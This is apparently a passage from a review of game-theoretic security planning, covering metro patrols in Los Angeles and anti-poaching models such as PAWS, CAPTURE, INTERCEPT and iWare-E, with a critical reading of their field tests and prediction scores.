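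A more demanding test would have compared the game-theoretic schedules with posting officers at the most crowded stations every day. Riders would hardly have had time to learn to avoid those officers in three weeks, so fixed posts might have caught as many people or more. Delle Fave and colleagues raise this possibility and say they had no time to test it. They expect fixed posts to fail in the long run as passengers learn where the officers are, which is plausible and was one of the sheriff's department's reasons for wanting random patrols. Without that comparison, the extra captures could be due to the ridership figures alone, which a much simpler program could also use. The researchers suggested an experiment lasting about a year to see how riders react, but noted that security agencies dislike long experiments because they interfere with everyday work.

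The results also cast doubt on the model's payoffs for riders, which the designers had considered straightforward to set because fares and fines are public. The real payoffs also depended on the officers' leniency, and only about a third of captures led to a citation. If every citation cost the rider the full $200, the average penalty was about $65, not $100, and a rider who knew this would evade whenever the chance of inspection was below 2.3 percent.

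### Terrorists on the same line

The sheriff's department also wanted patrols against terrorism and ordinary crime. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System), which solves a separate game for each threat. ARMOR had put several attacker types into one game, but those types differed only in their payoffs. The designers of MOPSS thought that fare evaders, terrorists and thieves make decisions too differently for a single game to cover them.

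MOPSS models the terrorist much as ARMOR does. He chooses among 32 targets, most of them individual levels of stations. Experts from the department helped set the payoffs, which depend on the number of passengers and on what losing the station would cost the city. The designers assumed that most patrol teams had a 70 percent chance of preventing an attack where they were present, and that some teams had a higher chance when they worked together.

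An exercise with 80 security personnel at ten stations compared these schedules with the department's. Officers followed the department's schedule for three hours in the morning and the program's for three hours in the afternoon, and both had the same total patrol time. The human planners had given every station 45 minutes, and even this simple plan took them a whole working day to make.

Every half hour, observers at each station filled in a questionnaire, rating their agreement with 12 statements about security there. A shorter paper by the same researchers, also titled *Security Games in the Field*, reports that the program's schedule scored higher on every statement but one. That statement was about whether the schedule had kept officers from finishing what they were doing, which observers could not judge without seeing the schedule.

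This is decent evidence that the program saves planners' time and produces patrols that look good to observers. It is hardly evidence about terrorists, because nobody played the attacker. The program's schedule also always came second, so the afternoon patrols may have benefited from the morning's practice. A team trying to carry a mock bomb to a platform under each schedule would have tested the 70 percent figure, at least for the methods the team thought of.

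### Offenders who decide on the spot

In *Defending Against Opportunistic Criminals*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues argue that most urban offenders don't plan a crime until they see an opportunity, such as an unattended bag, and that the Stackelberg attacker plans too much and adapts too little to represent them. They propose an opportunistic security game, in which the offender travels around the metro looking for opportunities. If he meets an officer at a station, he commits no crime there. Otherwise, he commits one with a probability that depends on how attractive the station is. Then he decides where to go next.

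From station i, the value he places on station j is

Eⱼ = (1 − bⱼ)Aⱼ / dᵢⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the station's attractiveness, bⱼ is the chance he gives to finding an officer there, and dᵢⱼ is the travel time. He picks station j with probability Eⱼ^λ / Σₕ Eₕ^λ, a variant of quantal response. Suppose one station has an attractiveness of 0.5, is one step away, and seems to have an officer 20 percent of the time. Another has an attractiveness of 0.9, is three steps away, and seems to have an officer 10 percent of the time. The nearer station is worth 0.4 to him and the farther one 0.27, so with λ = 1 he goes to the nearer one about 60 percent of the time.

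This offender's beliefs about the patrols lie between the officers' true habits and the assumption that they move at random, much as in COBRA. When he sees an officer, he also uses her current position to guess where she will be a few minutes later.

In simulations, patrols planned against this offender led to less crime than random patrols or patrols planned against a Stackelberg attacker. They still did better when the planner had the wrong λ or misjudged how biased the offender's beliefs were. But the simulated offenders all followed the new model, and the researchers drew each station's attractiveness at random. The simulations show that planning for the wrong attacker can lead to more crime, but they don't show which model best describes offenders on the Los Angeles Metro.

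MOPSS used this model for its crime patrols, with attractiveness based on past crimes at each station. In a trial held on two days, two pairs of officers each patrolled seven stations for two hours. The trial showed that officers could follow the schedules, and they wrote five citations and made two arrests. The researchers say that these results validate the model, but they had no results from another schedule for comparison. Arrests are also a strange measure of success here, because the offender in the model never commits a crime when an officer is present.

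In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues used an online game to study the offender's choices. Players traveled between six metro stations collecting stars, and got none if they met one of two patrolling officers. They earned a dollar plus a cent for each star. They could see the average time officers spent at each station, but not where the officers were at that moment. The researchers used data from 167 people who passed a comprehension check.

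The formula of Zhang and colleagues predicted the players' moves better than a model of perfect rationality, but worse than versions of SUQR that added up each station's stars, coverage, distance and number of connections. The best model also adjusted for how players perceived probabilities and how they compared a station's stars with those at their current station. It placed about a third of its predicted probability on the wrong moves, compared with about 43 percent for perfect rationality. Its advantage over simpler versions of SUQR was not statistically significant.

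As in Kar and colleagues' poaching game, players treated small chances of meeting an officer as smaller than they were and larger chances as larger, but they switched from underestimating to overestimating at a different probability. Under the values fitted to one of the best metro models, players treat a 25 percent chance of meeting an officer as 37 percent, compared with 17 percent in one of the poaching parks. A planner who used the values fitted to one game in the other would therefore correct in the wrong direction at that level of coverage.

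Zhang, Gholami and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Pace with Criminals*, point out that nobody had checked the earlier models of opportunistic offenders against real crime data. They obtained three years of crime reports and patrol assignments from the campus police at the University of Southern California, covering 3,285 eight-hour shifts in five patrol areas. From these records, the researchers estimated how offenders move between areas and how likely they are to commit a crime when officers are nearby, rather than assuming what offenders want and how they choose. The records do not show how many offenders were in each area, so the researchers inferred that number from the crimes and patrols.

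The researchers repeatedly trained the model on eight months of data and used it to predict crime in the ninth. Its predicted totals were closer to the real number of crimes than those of simpler models, including ones that predicted crime directly from past crime or patrols. They then used the model to choose patrols for ten days and projected about 50 percent less crime than under the assignments the campus police had used.

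The best plan in this model does not need to be random, because offenders react to the officers on patrol rather than to the probabilities behind the schedule. Offenders may still change their habits when patrols change, so the researchers recommend updating the model often. In simulations, frequent updates led to fewer crimes than learning the model once and keeping it.

The projected reduction is reliable only if the model correctly estimates how patrols affect crime. The campus police did not assign officers at random. If they sent more officers where they expected trouble, the records could make patrols look less effective than they are, or even harmful, much as some early data in the poaching game suggested that rangers attracted poachers. The model can predict next month's crimes well while the police patrol as usual and still be wrong about what would happen under a new plan. The projection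 also assumed that offenders would behave the same way during the ten days.

The campus police could have checked the projection by following the recommended patrols on some shifts and their own on others, as the sheriff's department did on the Blue Line. Zhang, Gholami and colleagues report no such trial. The campus police were already using the group's software to map crimes and plan patrols, and the researchers planned to add the learned model later.

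## The first anti-poaching patrols in Uganda and Malaysia

Poaching looked like the best test a security game was likely to get. Terrorists attack airports and ports so rarely that the designers of ARMOR and PROTECT had almost no attacks to learn from, and riders on the Blue Line had only three weeks to notice a new kind of patrol. Poachers set snares all year, often in the same park and against the same rangers, who write down what they find. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers recorded 2,352 poaching attacks in 2012 alone, according to *Making the most of Our Regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues). Critchlow, Plumptre and colleagues (2015) studied ranger records from the area going back to 1999.

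Researchers could therefore hope to learn how attackers choose targets by studying real attackers instead of students and online workers. They could also plan a few months of patrols, see where snares turned up, correct the model and try again.

The group behind ARMOR and researchers at the Ugandan park wrote a program for this purpose called PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security). Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) describe the first version in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*. They cite a study from Tanzania that found one ranger for every 167 square kilometers, while New York City has about 28 police officers per square kilometer. A poacher can leave a snare, a wire loop that traps passing animals, and come back later, so rangers usually find the snare without the poacher.

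### The poacher in the first version

The first version of PAWS divided the park into one-square-kilometer cells and treated each as a target. An attack meant placing a snare in a cell. A poacher who chose an unguarded cell gained more if it held many animals and less if he had to travel far to reach it. If rangers covered the cell, he paid a fine and gained nothing from the trip. The rangers lost more by missing a snare where there were many animals, but their reward for a catch was the same everywhere.

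In the model, poachers chose targets using SUQR, the weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty that had done well in the laboratory. Yang and colleagues had fitted separate weights for each of about 760 online players and found that the weights varied between players, so they gave each modeled poacher his own, drawn from a normal distribution. The program was to begin with a maximin plan and then update the distribution from evidence, mostly snares with no known owner. The rest of the evidence would come from captured poachers who confessed where they had set their snares.

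Yang and colleagues assumed that each poacher acted alone and knew the rangers' mixed strategy perfectly. They had some reason to expect good surveillance, because rangers knew that villagers told poachers when patrols left and where they went. They left the study of poachers who were less well informed, or who worked together, to future research.

Before the field tests, Yang and colleagues tried the program on a simulated area of 64 square kilometers, modeled on part of the park. The patrols it planned were very close to the best possible, though the simulated poachers all followed SUQR.

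### Seven days on foot

Rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park tested PAWS for three days in the spring of 2014. The researchers then worked with two conservation organizations, Panthera and Rimba, to test it in a Malaysian forest, where a team patrolled for four days in November. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *PAWS*, list four faults that these tests exposed.

The program ignored terrain. One route in Uganda ran across a lake, and the rangers walked along the shore instead. In Malaysia, a route led north over ground so steep that the patrol turned northwest, where the slope was gentler.

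Yang and colleagues had known that people cover less ground in hilly forest than on grassland, but had assumed grassland everywhere to keep the distances simple. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Deploying PAWS*, call the severity of the problem "completely unanticipated". The high value assigned to lakes may explain the route across the lake. Because animals gather at water, the earlier simulation had treated lakes as areas of high animal density and concentrated its patrols there. A program that does this and does not account for rangers being unable to cross lakes is likely to plan such routes.

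It also treated payoffs as known and fixed. For the Malaysian patrol, the researchers calculated each cell's value from animals and signs of people recorded between April and September, though the animals could have moved by November. They spread these values into neighboring cells to fill in places with no records.

The routes were too coarse for a large forest. A line from one square kilometer to the next does not show a patrol which side of a hill to take. Smaller cells would have given better directions, but would have produced more possible routes than the first version could handle.

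Finally, the program could assign coverage that no set of real routes would deliver. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with four cells, one of which contains the base camp. Each of the three possible routes covers the camp's cell and one other. The program might assign 80 percent coverage to the camp's cell and 20, 50 and 50 percent to the others. The total is right for a patrol that covers two cells a day, but every route includes the camp's cell, so coverage of the other three can add up to only 100 percent, not 120. The designers of the air marshals' and fare inspectors' schedules had already dealt with this problem, but it may have been easier to overlook in a park, which has no timetable.

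### Errors about rangers and errors about poachers

The coarse routes and the impossible coverage were errors about the defender, like the interrupted patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. The fixed payoffs were an error about what the poacher stood to gain and what the rangers stood to lose, because both depended on the number of animals.

The first version of PAWS left out terrain, which affects both poachers and patrols. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Deploying PAWS to Combat Poaching* that hills and water change the effort of moving around for both. Tigers and some other mammals travel along ridgelines and streams, so poachers set traps there. Poachers also use these paths themselves, and patrols find them easier to walk than slopes. Suppose two cells hold equally many animals and lie equally far from the road, but one has a ridge running through it and the other is a steep hillside.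 The first version of PAWS treated them as equally attractive to a poacher and equally easy to patrol. In a real forest, the cell with the ridge is probably better for the poacher and easier for the rangers.

None of the four faults concerned the poacher's rationality or his knowledge of the patrols. A week of walking can reveal a lake, but not how poachers weigh the risk of capture against the number of animals, or whether they know the odds of meeting a patrol. The tests therefore did not examine the game's most distinctive assumptions.

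### A street map of the forest

The researchers went on patrol with the Malaysian team before rebuilding the program. The new version kept the one-kilometer cells as targets but divided each into 400 squares, 50 meters on a side, and used contour lines and earlier patrol tracks to identify the squares people could easily cross. It then marked points where a patrol could pass from one cell to the next, along with base camps and mountaintops, and joined the points within each cell by the easiest paths. Fang and colleagues call the result a virtual street map. Each patrol is a route along these streets that starts and ends at the base camp.

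The program measures the length of a route by effort. On gentle slopes it uses a hillwalkers' rule that counts each kilometer of climbing as eight extra kilometers on flat ground. A one-kilometer path that climbs 200 meters counts as 2.6 kilometers toward the daily limit of ten. The program uses a different formula for steeper slopes and rules out anything above 30 degrees. It also adds distance to paths that leave the ridgelines and streams, so routes tend to follow these features.

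Some of the changes reflected what patrols would be willing to do. In one draft of the map, a route went up to a mountaintop, a short way down the other side and back up again. The designers expected patrols to skip the descent, so they made mountaintops into points where a route could turn around. They limited working time as well as distance, because walking back along the same ridge takes less time when a patrol doesn't have to record the same tracks and snares twice.

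### Choosing patrols by regret

To deal with uncertain payoffs, the new version gives each cell a range of values instead of a single number. The range is narrow where rangers have patrolled often and wide where they have rarely been. Nguyen and colleagues' ARROW algorithm then looks for the patrol plan with the smallest maximum regret over those ranges.

Write F(c, v) for the rangers' expected utility if they use coverage plan c, the true payoffs are v, and poachers respond according to SUQR. The regret of the plan is

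R(c, v) = maxₓ F(x, v) − F(c, v),

where x stands for any plan the rangers could have used. Regret is thus the utility they lose by not having known the payoffs. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues had already used minimax regret in security games, but with a perfectly rational attacker and a defender who knew her own payoffs.

Nguyen and colleagues give a zero-sum example with one patrol and two areas.

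| Area | Poacher's gain if unguarded | Poacher's loss if guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | 9 to 10 |

With SUQR weights of −10 for coverage, 2 for reward and 0.2 for penalty, ARROW sends the patrol to area 1 on 35 percent of days and to area 2 on 65 percent. The poacher payoffs that make this plan perform worst are a gain of 3 and a loss of 0 in area 1, and a gain of 5 and a loss of 10 in area 2. With these payoffs, about 73 percent of snares go to area 1, and the rangers' expected utility is −0.14. If the rangers had known the payoffs, they would have spent 48 percent of days in area 1. Most poachers would then have gone to area 2, where a catch is worth 10 to the rangers, and the rangers' expected utility would have been 2.06. The plan's regret is the difference, 2.06 − (−0.14) = 2.20.

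The 48 percent plan is not the better choice before the payoffs are known, because they might lie elsewhere in their ranges. The table below adds a second case, in which a poacher gains 2 or loses 2 in area 1 and gains 7 or loses 9 in area 2.

| Share of days in areas 1 and 2 | Utility, first case | Utility, second case | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 52% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 35% and 65% (ARROW) | −0.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
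| 18% and 82% | −2.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

ARROW's plan is the best of the three in neither case, but it is never more than 2.2 short.

ARROW cannot check every combination of payoffs, so it starts with a random sample from the ranges and finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret for that sample. It then searches the ranges for the payoffs that give this plan the most regret, adds them to the sample and repeats the process until the search finds none that increase the plan's maximum regret.

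PAWS also has to check that real routes can deliver the plan. There are about a trillion possible routes on the street map, so the program generates only as many as it needs for the check. If the plan fails the check, the program adds a rule that excludes it, and ARROW computes another. In the four-cell example, the rule is that the camp's cell must have at least as much coverage as the other three combined.

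This method protects rangers who are unsure how many animals a cell holds. It still depends on the SUQR weights being right and on poachers choosing cells for their animals. Wider ranges would not help against a poacher who cares about something the payoffs omit, as the bomber on Flight 253 did.

Yang and colleagues wanted patrols to deter poaching, but SUQR as PAWS uses it only divides a given number of attacks among the cells. More coverage in one cell moves snares to other cells without reducing the total. In the first case of the example, the rangers do well when poachers go to area 2 because finding a snare there counts as a large gain, though real park managers would prefer that nobody set the snare at all.

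Nguyen and colleagues compared ARROW's plans with past patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park, using ten random samples of 50 cells. ARROW's plans had much lower maximum regret in every sample, as expected, because ARROW minimizes it and the rangers had never tried to. The comparison used real animal counts and patrols, but the poachers' responses came from the model.

### What the Malaysian patrols found

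By 2015 teams in Malaysia were using PAWS regularly. Each patrol of three to seven people spent four or five days in the forest and walked about nine kilometers a day. For each base camp the program suggested about a dozen routes with their probabilities, and a person used these to plan the patrols. On one day in August 2015 that Fang and colleagues mapped, the patrol mostly kept to its suggested route, so the terrain repairs had evidently worked.

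| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS routes through new areas | Earlier patrols for a tiger survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, km | 130.11 | 20.1 | 624.75 |
| Signs of people per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

PAWS patrols found about 50 percent more signs of people per kilometer than the earlier patrols, and more than twice as many signs of animals. Fang and colleagues concede that this is not a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols had a different purpose. The sample is also small. The PAWS patrols covered 130 kilometers, which is about 14 days of walking at the average daily distance, or three trips.

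Even if the difference is real, the street map could account for all of it. The new routes followed ridgelines, which animals and poachers use, so rangers with a good map and no model of the poacher might have found as much. Patrol planners said the program's most probable routes were close to the ones they would have chosen themselves. Fang and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the routes were practical and could save planners work, but it also suggests that the game theory had not changed the patrols very much.

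The signs from new areas are more interesting, though they come from only 20 kilometers. Some were evidence of people in places missing from the old records because patrols had never been there. Fang and colleagues added an option for planners to set how often patrols explore new areas. Familiar routes are easier to walk, but poachers could learn to avoid them.

### Poachers who know the odds

The deployed version of PAWS still assumed that poachers observe the rangers' mixed strategy before choosing a cell. Some of its designers had already criticized this assumption in *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015), which calls it "inappropriate" for poaching because poachers often lack the means to follow every change in the patrols and put less effort into each attack than a terrorist would.

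In one example, a ranger guards one of two equally valuable areas each day. She has chosen between them at random for a year, so poachers divide their snares equally and she finds half. Now suppose that poachers reconsider every two weeks, based on what they last saw. If she guards only the first area for two weeks, she still finds half the snares. The poachers then move to the second area, and if she moves there too, she finds all of them. Over the month she finds 75 percent. If she planned as though poachers always knew the current odds of her guarding each area, she would miss this opportunity.

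In simulations, Fang, Stone and Tambe let poachers respond to a mixture of current and past patrols. Planning ahead helped rangers considerably when poachers based more than half of their beliefs on past patrols, but made little difference when poachers were fully up to date. It could backfire if poachers remembered more than rangers expected, because they could exploit the pattern. Rangers who don't know how closely poachers watch them are therefore fairly safe assuming that poachers know the current patrol odds.

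A poacher with friends among the villagers whom Yang and colleagues mention could learn from them where the rangers are going that day. Randomizing the patrols does little to stop a poacher who has this information.

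## Predicting where poachers set snares

SUQR, which PAWS used to predict where poachers would go, had predicted the choices of paid volunteers well, but nobody had tested it on poachers. The ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park made that possible, because they covered about 2,500 one-square-kilometer cells and showed how much rangers had patrolled each one since 2003 and what signs of illegal activity they had found there.

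Nguyen and colleagues used 12 years of these records to test SUQR and a replacement they called CAPTURE. SUQR assumed that the number of poachers was known, that periods were unrelated, and that rangers saw every sign of poaching, even though poachers hide their snares in grass or forest.

### What a missed snare does to the records

Suppose poachers set snares in 30 of 100 similar cells. Rangers visit all 100 and find snares in 40 percent of the cells that have them. They record 12 cells as attacked and 88 as not attacked. But 18 of the 88 contain snares, so a record of "no attack" is wrong about one time in five.

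Now suppose rangers hurry through another 100 cells, which poachers like just as much, and find snares in only 10 percent of the cells that have them, so they record three attacks. A model that assumes the records are complete will rate the first area four times as dangerous as the second, and rangers who follow it will return to the area they already search most thoroughly.

CAPTURE deals with this by estimating two probabilities for each cell. The first is the chance that poachers attack it in period t:

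P(attack) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)), where z = λ₁aₜ₋₁ + λ₂cₜ + Σₖ μₖxₖ + μ₀

Here aₜ₋₁ is 1 if poachers attacked the cell in the previous period and 0 if they did not, and cₜ is the cell's coverage probability. The xₖ are seven features of the cell: animal density, slope, habitat, plant growth, and the distances to roads, rivers and villages. The second probability is the chance that rangers find a sign of an attack that has happened:

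P(finding, given an attack) = cₜ × exp(y) / (1 + exp(y)), where y = Σₖ wₖxₖ + w₀

The fraction in this formula is the chance that rangers who are in the cell notice anything. In the example above, cₜ is 1 and the fraction is 0.4, so the chance of a finding is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The model assumes that rangers never report a snare that isn't there. When they visit a cell and find nothing, the chance that poachers were there is still

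(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.20.

CAPTURE gives every cell its own chance of attack, so it doesn't require the number of poachers as an input. Patrols in the model can also reduce the total number of attacks, whereas in SUQR they only moved attacks between cells. Rangers' records include only the attacks they found, so the program has to estimate which cells poachers attacked, fit the weights to that estimate, use the new weights to improve the estimate, and repeat.

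Nguyen and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen cell with a finding above a randomly chosen cell without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. SUQR had best predicted the choices of online workers, but it averaged about 0.57 at predicting where rangers would find signs of poachers, which is not much better than guessing. CAPTURE averaged about 0.74.

SUQR's account of how poachers choose may not have been its main problem. When Nguyen and colleagues removed CAPTURE's memory of past attacks, it still scored 0.71 using a weighted sum of features, much like SUQR's, and an allowance for missed snares. The comparison also favored CAPTURE in one respect, because the models were given rangers' patrol locations and tested on what the rangers found. A model that accounts for rangers finding more where they search more will do well on such a test, even if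 it captures little about poachers' behavior.

CAPTURE's weights are also hard to interpret as facts about how poachers behave. In one set of weights, an attack in the previous period multiplied the odds of another by about 70. This may be because poachers return to places where they have succeeded, or because a cell has some lasting attraction that none of the seven features records. Such an attraction would produce a large weight even if each poacher came only once.

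### Forty-one models and two test years

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues wanted to forecast where poachers would strike next so that rangers could go there. CAPTURE was hard to use for this because it predicts attacks from patrols in the same period, which have not happened yet when a manager needs the forecast. Poachers may also not know about current patrols.

Kar and colleagues therefore built a variant that used the previous period's patrols. They also tried a simpler detection formula, in which the chance of finding an attack is 1 − exp(−βc), where β measures patrol efficiency. Another variant assumed that poachers were much less likely to enter areas that are hard to reach. None of these changes produced good forecasts.

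The researchers then turned to decision trees, despite initial doubts. A decision tree sorts cells by a series of questions, such as whether a cell is near a road and, if it is, whether it has many animals. The training algorithm selects questions that separate the cells where rangers found poaching from the rest, without using payoffs or a theory of choice.

The INTERCEPT system marks a cell as likely to be attacked if at least three of its five decision trees do. One tree is standard. Two give less weight to false alarms, since an apparent false alarm may be a snare that rangers missed. The other two also check whether a cell is next to several cells that an earlier tree marked, which helps identify clusters. If one vote out of five had been enough in 2015, the system would have caught 68 percent of the attacked cells, but only 23 percent of the cells it marked would have had recorded attacks.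 With majority voting, the figures were 41 and 63 percent.

Kar and colleagues compared 41 models, with 193 variants in total. They trained the models on records from 2003 to 2013 and tested them on 2014, then trained on records up to 2014 and tested on 2015.

Counting false alarms would have been misleading when so many negatives are unreliable. For predictions of attacks, the researchers therefore relied partly on a score called L&L, after Lee and Liu, who proposed it:

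L&L = r² / s,

where r is the share of known attacked cells that the model marks and s is the share of all cells that it marks. A model that marks every cell has r = 1 and s = 1, so it scores 1. INTERCEPT marked 45 percent of the attacked cells in 2014 and scored 5.83, which means that it marked only about 3.5 percent of all cells.

| Model | L&L, 2014 | L&L, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell marked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
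| Each cell marked by a coin toss | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's patrols | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| The same, with simpler detection | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| One standard decision tree | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 |

The variant of CAPTURE that rangers could have used for forecasting scored 0.87, which is poor but better than chance. A model that marks cells at random scores the share of cells it marks. This variant marked about 37 percent of cells, so random marking would have scored 0.37. Even so, rangers can't use a forecast that marks more than a third of a park for patrol.

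### Why five trees beat CAPTURE

Kar and colleagues first blame the data, because rangers had recorded attacks in only 3 percent of the cells in the 2014 test, and cells with no recorded attack may still have been attacked. The researchers argue that a complicated model can perform poorly on such data, whereas a decision tree can use fewer examples to capture abrupt changes, such as an effect of distance that stops at a certain point.

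They also point to the way CAPTURE learns. It adjusts its weights until it predicts the rangers' findings well, but many combinations of attack and detection rates predict the same findings. In the example of the 100 cells, rangers would make 12 findings if poachers attacked 30 percent of the cells and rangers detected 40 percent of the attacks, or if poachers attacked every cell and rangers detected 12 percent. These cases are hard to tell apart from the records alone, but they lead to very different patrols. CAPTURE sometimes made this sort of error, predicting that poachers were almost certain to attack 80 percent of the park.

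INTERCEPT avoids the problem by hardly modeling detection when it predicts attacks. In *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018) criticize it for assuming that rangers detect everything, as Nguyen and colleagues had criticized SUQR. The assumption probably did less harm in INTERCEPT because Kar and colleagues counted a cell in the training data as attackable if rangers had found poaching there even once during the training period. If poachers use a cell every year and rangers have a 20 percent chance of noticing each year, the rangers will miss it in all 11 years from 2003 to 2013 only about 9 percent of the time.

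The cutoff chosen for CAPTURE may have widened INTERCEPT's lead. CAPTURE produces probabilities, but L&L requires a yes or no for each cell, so Kar and colleagues marked every cell with at least the average probability as a yes. In 2015 this rule marked about 37 percent of the park, whereas INTERCEPT marked about 5 percent. A stricter cutoff might have improved CAPTURE's score, but it probably would not have closed the gap, because INTERCEPT also led on a measure of predicted findings that does not depend on one cutoff, by 0.45 to 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015.

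The researchers also removed about 10 percent of the test data, where cells with the same features and level of patrolling had different outcomes in training and testing, because they reasoned that no model could predict these correctly. But real forecasts have to cover such cells, so all the scores are probably too high. The best of the 193 variants tried on the same two years probably also owes some of its score to luck.

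The 2015 results are especially hard to interpret because the way rangers collected data changed that year. The share of test cells with recorded attacks rose from 3 to 7 percent. CAPTURE's score fell from 3.52 to 1.08 and INTERCEPT's from 5.83 to 3.46. Kar and colleagues take this as a sign that INTERCEPT is more flexible, which is useful in a park where record-keeping changes. But these scores are weak evidence about whether CAPTURE's model of poachers was wrong, since poachers may have behaved in 2015 much as they had before.

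The only tree-based model to beat CAPTURE in both years was a vote among five trees. A single standard tree scored about half as much as CAPTURE in 2014, and some more elaborate versions scored even lower. The results therefore don't show that trees are better than behavioral models in general.

L&L is a fair substitute for counting false alarms only if the attacks rangers find are typical of all attacks. If rangers mostly find snares near their posts, a model that has learned where they look will score well while missing the snares deep in the forest. Testing on historical records can't reveal this error, because the records don't include the snares rangers never found.

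Whatever the reason for its scores, INTERCEPT had practical advantages. CAPTURE took about six hours to run, and rangers in Uganda had little computing power. An expert from the Wildlife Conservation Society could read the rules in INTERCEPT's decision trees and judge whether they made sense. Kar and colleagues say the authorities would not have tested a model they could not interpret.

### Weighing a record by the distance walked

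Gholami and colleagues returned to the problem of missed snares with a method called iWare-E. It treats a record of "no attack" as more reliable when rangers have walked five kilometers in a cell than when they have walked half a kilometer, and it avoids having to estimate whether each cell had an undetected attack.

The program trains a series of models on the same records, starting with one that uses all of them. For each later model, it excludes cells where rangers found no snares and walked less than a minimum distance in three months. This minimum rises from one model to the next, up to 7.5 kilometers. With a minimum of two kilometers, for example, the program excludes a cell where rangers walked half a kilometer if they found nothing, but keeps it if they found a snare. The program then takes a vote among the models, and which models it counts for a cell depends on how much rangers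 are expected to patrol there.

The first version of the paper reported that iWare-E raised AUC by up to 34 percent, but Gholami and colleagues dropped that figure from the abstract of a corrected version. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) later tested a refined form of iWare-E on two Ugandan parks and a Cambodian one. It raised AUC by 0.10 on average. For decision trees in Queen Elizabeth, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.72. The gain is worthwhile, but the model still ranks many cells in the wrong order.

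Xu and colleagues also used a model that estimates its uncertainty about each cell, and planned patrols that avoid cells with uncertain forecasts. They say this increases snare detection by an average of 30 percent. But they scored the plans with the same formula that the cautious plan was built to maximize, so it was bound to score higher. Avoiding uncertain cells also keeps rangers out of the places with the fewest records, so those records remain sparse.

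*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to CAPTURE's division between attacks and findings. It predicts attacks with flow matching, a method related to the ones that generate images, and separately estimates how likely each patrol is to find them. Because the records are so limited, the program starts from a simple linear model's forecast and learns to correct it.

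Kong and colleagues scored each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds attacked cells without marking many others. The new model averaged 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, against 0.186 for ordinary logistic regression. The other methods they tried, including several neural networks, all did worse than logistic regression there. This supports Kar and colleagues' view that a complicated model needs more data than one park provides, though it also suggests that a good starting point can make up for part of the shortage. Kong and colleagues tested the model only on past records and left field trials for later.

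### A month in Queen Elizabeth

INTERCEPT was the first of these models to guide rangers. Kar and colleagues chose two areas of about nine square kilometers each, where the model predicted several attacks but rangers had seldom patrolled. They gave the rangers map coordinates and let them decide where in each area to search.

In one month the rangers found an elephant that poachers had killed for its tusks, a roll of elephant snares, a hidden store of ten antelope snares and one snare that had been set. Altogether they made 25 findings, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around the same areas since 2003.

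Most of the tenfold increase comes from 19 signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without those, the rangers made 6 findings, about three times the usual 2.08. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later summary by the research group, emphasizes that the rangers found snares three separate times, more than in 91 percent of past months.

Even the threefold increase is weak evidence for the forecast. Rangers had rarely gone to these areas, so they would have found little there before, even if poachers had come every week. Sending rangers to two neglected areas chosen at random might also have increased findings. Xu and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

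### Tests that hid the forecasts

A larger test in the same park, reported in *Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami and Ford, 2017), did have a comparison group. It used a new model that combined decision trees with a second model of how poaching spreads between neighboring cells and persists over time. The second model contributed only where rangers had made many findings per kilometer.

The researchers picked 27 areas of nine square kilometers each, none with an unusually high or low level of past patrolling. In five of them, the model predicted attacks in more than half the cells, and in the other 22 it predicted fewer. Rangers did not know which areas were which, so the forecast could not influence how hard they searched.

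In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues report that rangers found snares or snared animals 15 times over 130 kilometers of patrols in the five high-risk areas, and 4 times over 322 kilometers in the others. That is 0.12 findings per kilometer in the high-risk areas and 0.01 elsewhere. The average for the whole park a year earlier was 0.04. This paper is a summary and gives the length of the test as eight months, while the original paper describes five months of patrols with the same findings.

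The result depends heavily on one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any findings, and the published average and standard deviation imply that one of them had 12 of the 15. Without it, the other four high-risk areas averaged 0.75 findings each, compared with 0.18 in the low-risk areas. The forecast still looks useful, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the totals of 15 findings in high-risk areas and 4 in low-risk areas.

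A separate team led by Critchlow also ran a controlled test in Queen Elizabeth. The team used statistical models of where illegal activity occurs and did not model a game between rangers and poachers. Gholami and Ford report that rangers detected significantly more illegal activity in two of the three areas the team had selected.

### Murchison Falls and Srepok

Xu and colleagues then tested iWare-E in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They classified rarely patrolled areas as high, medium or low risk and again hid the labels from rangers. The table shows the number of patrolled cells where rangers found poaching.

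| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
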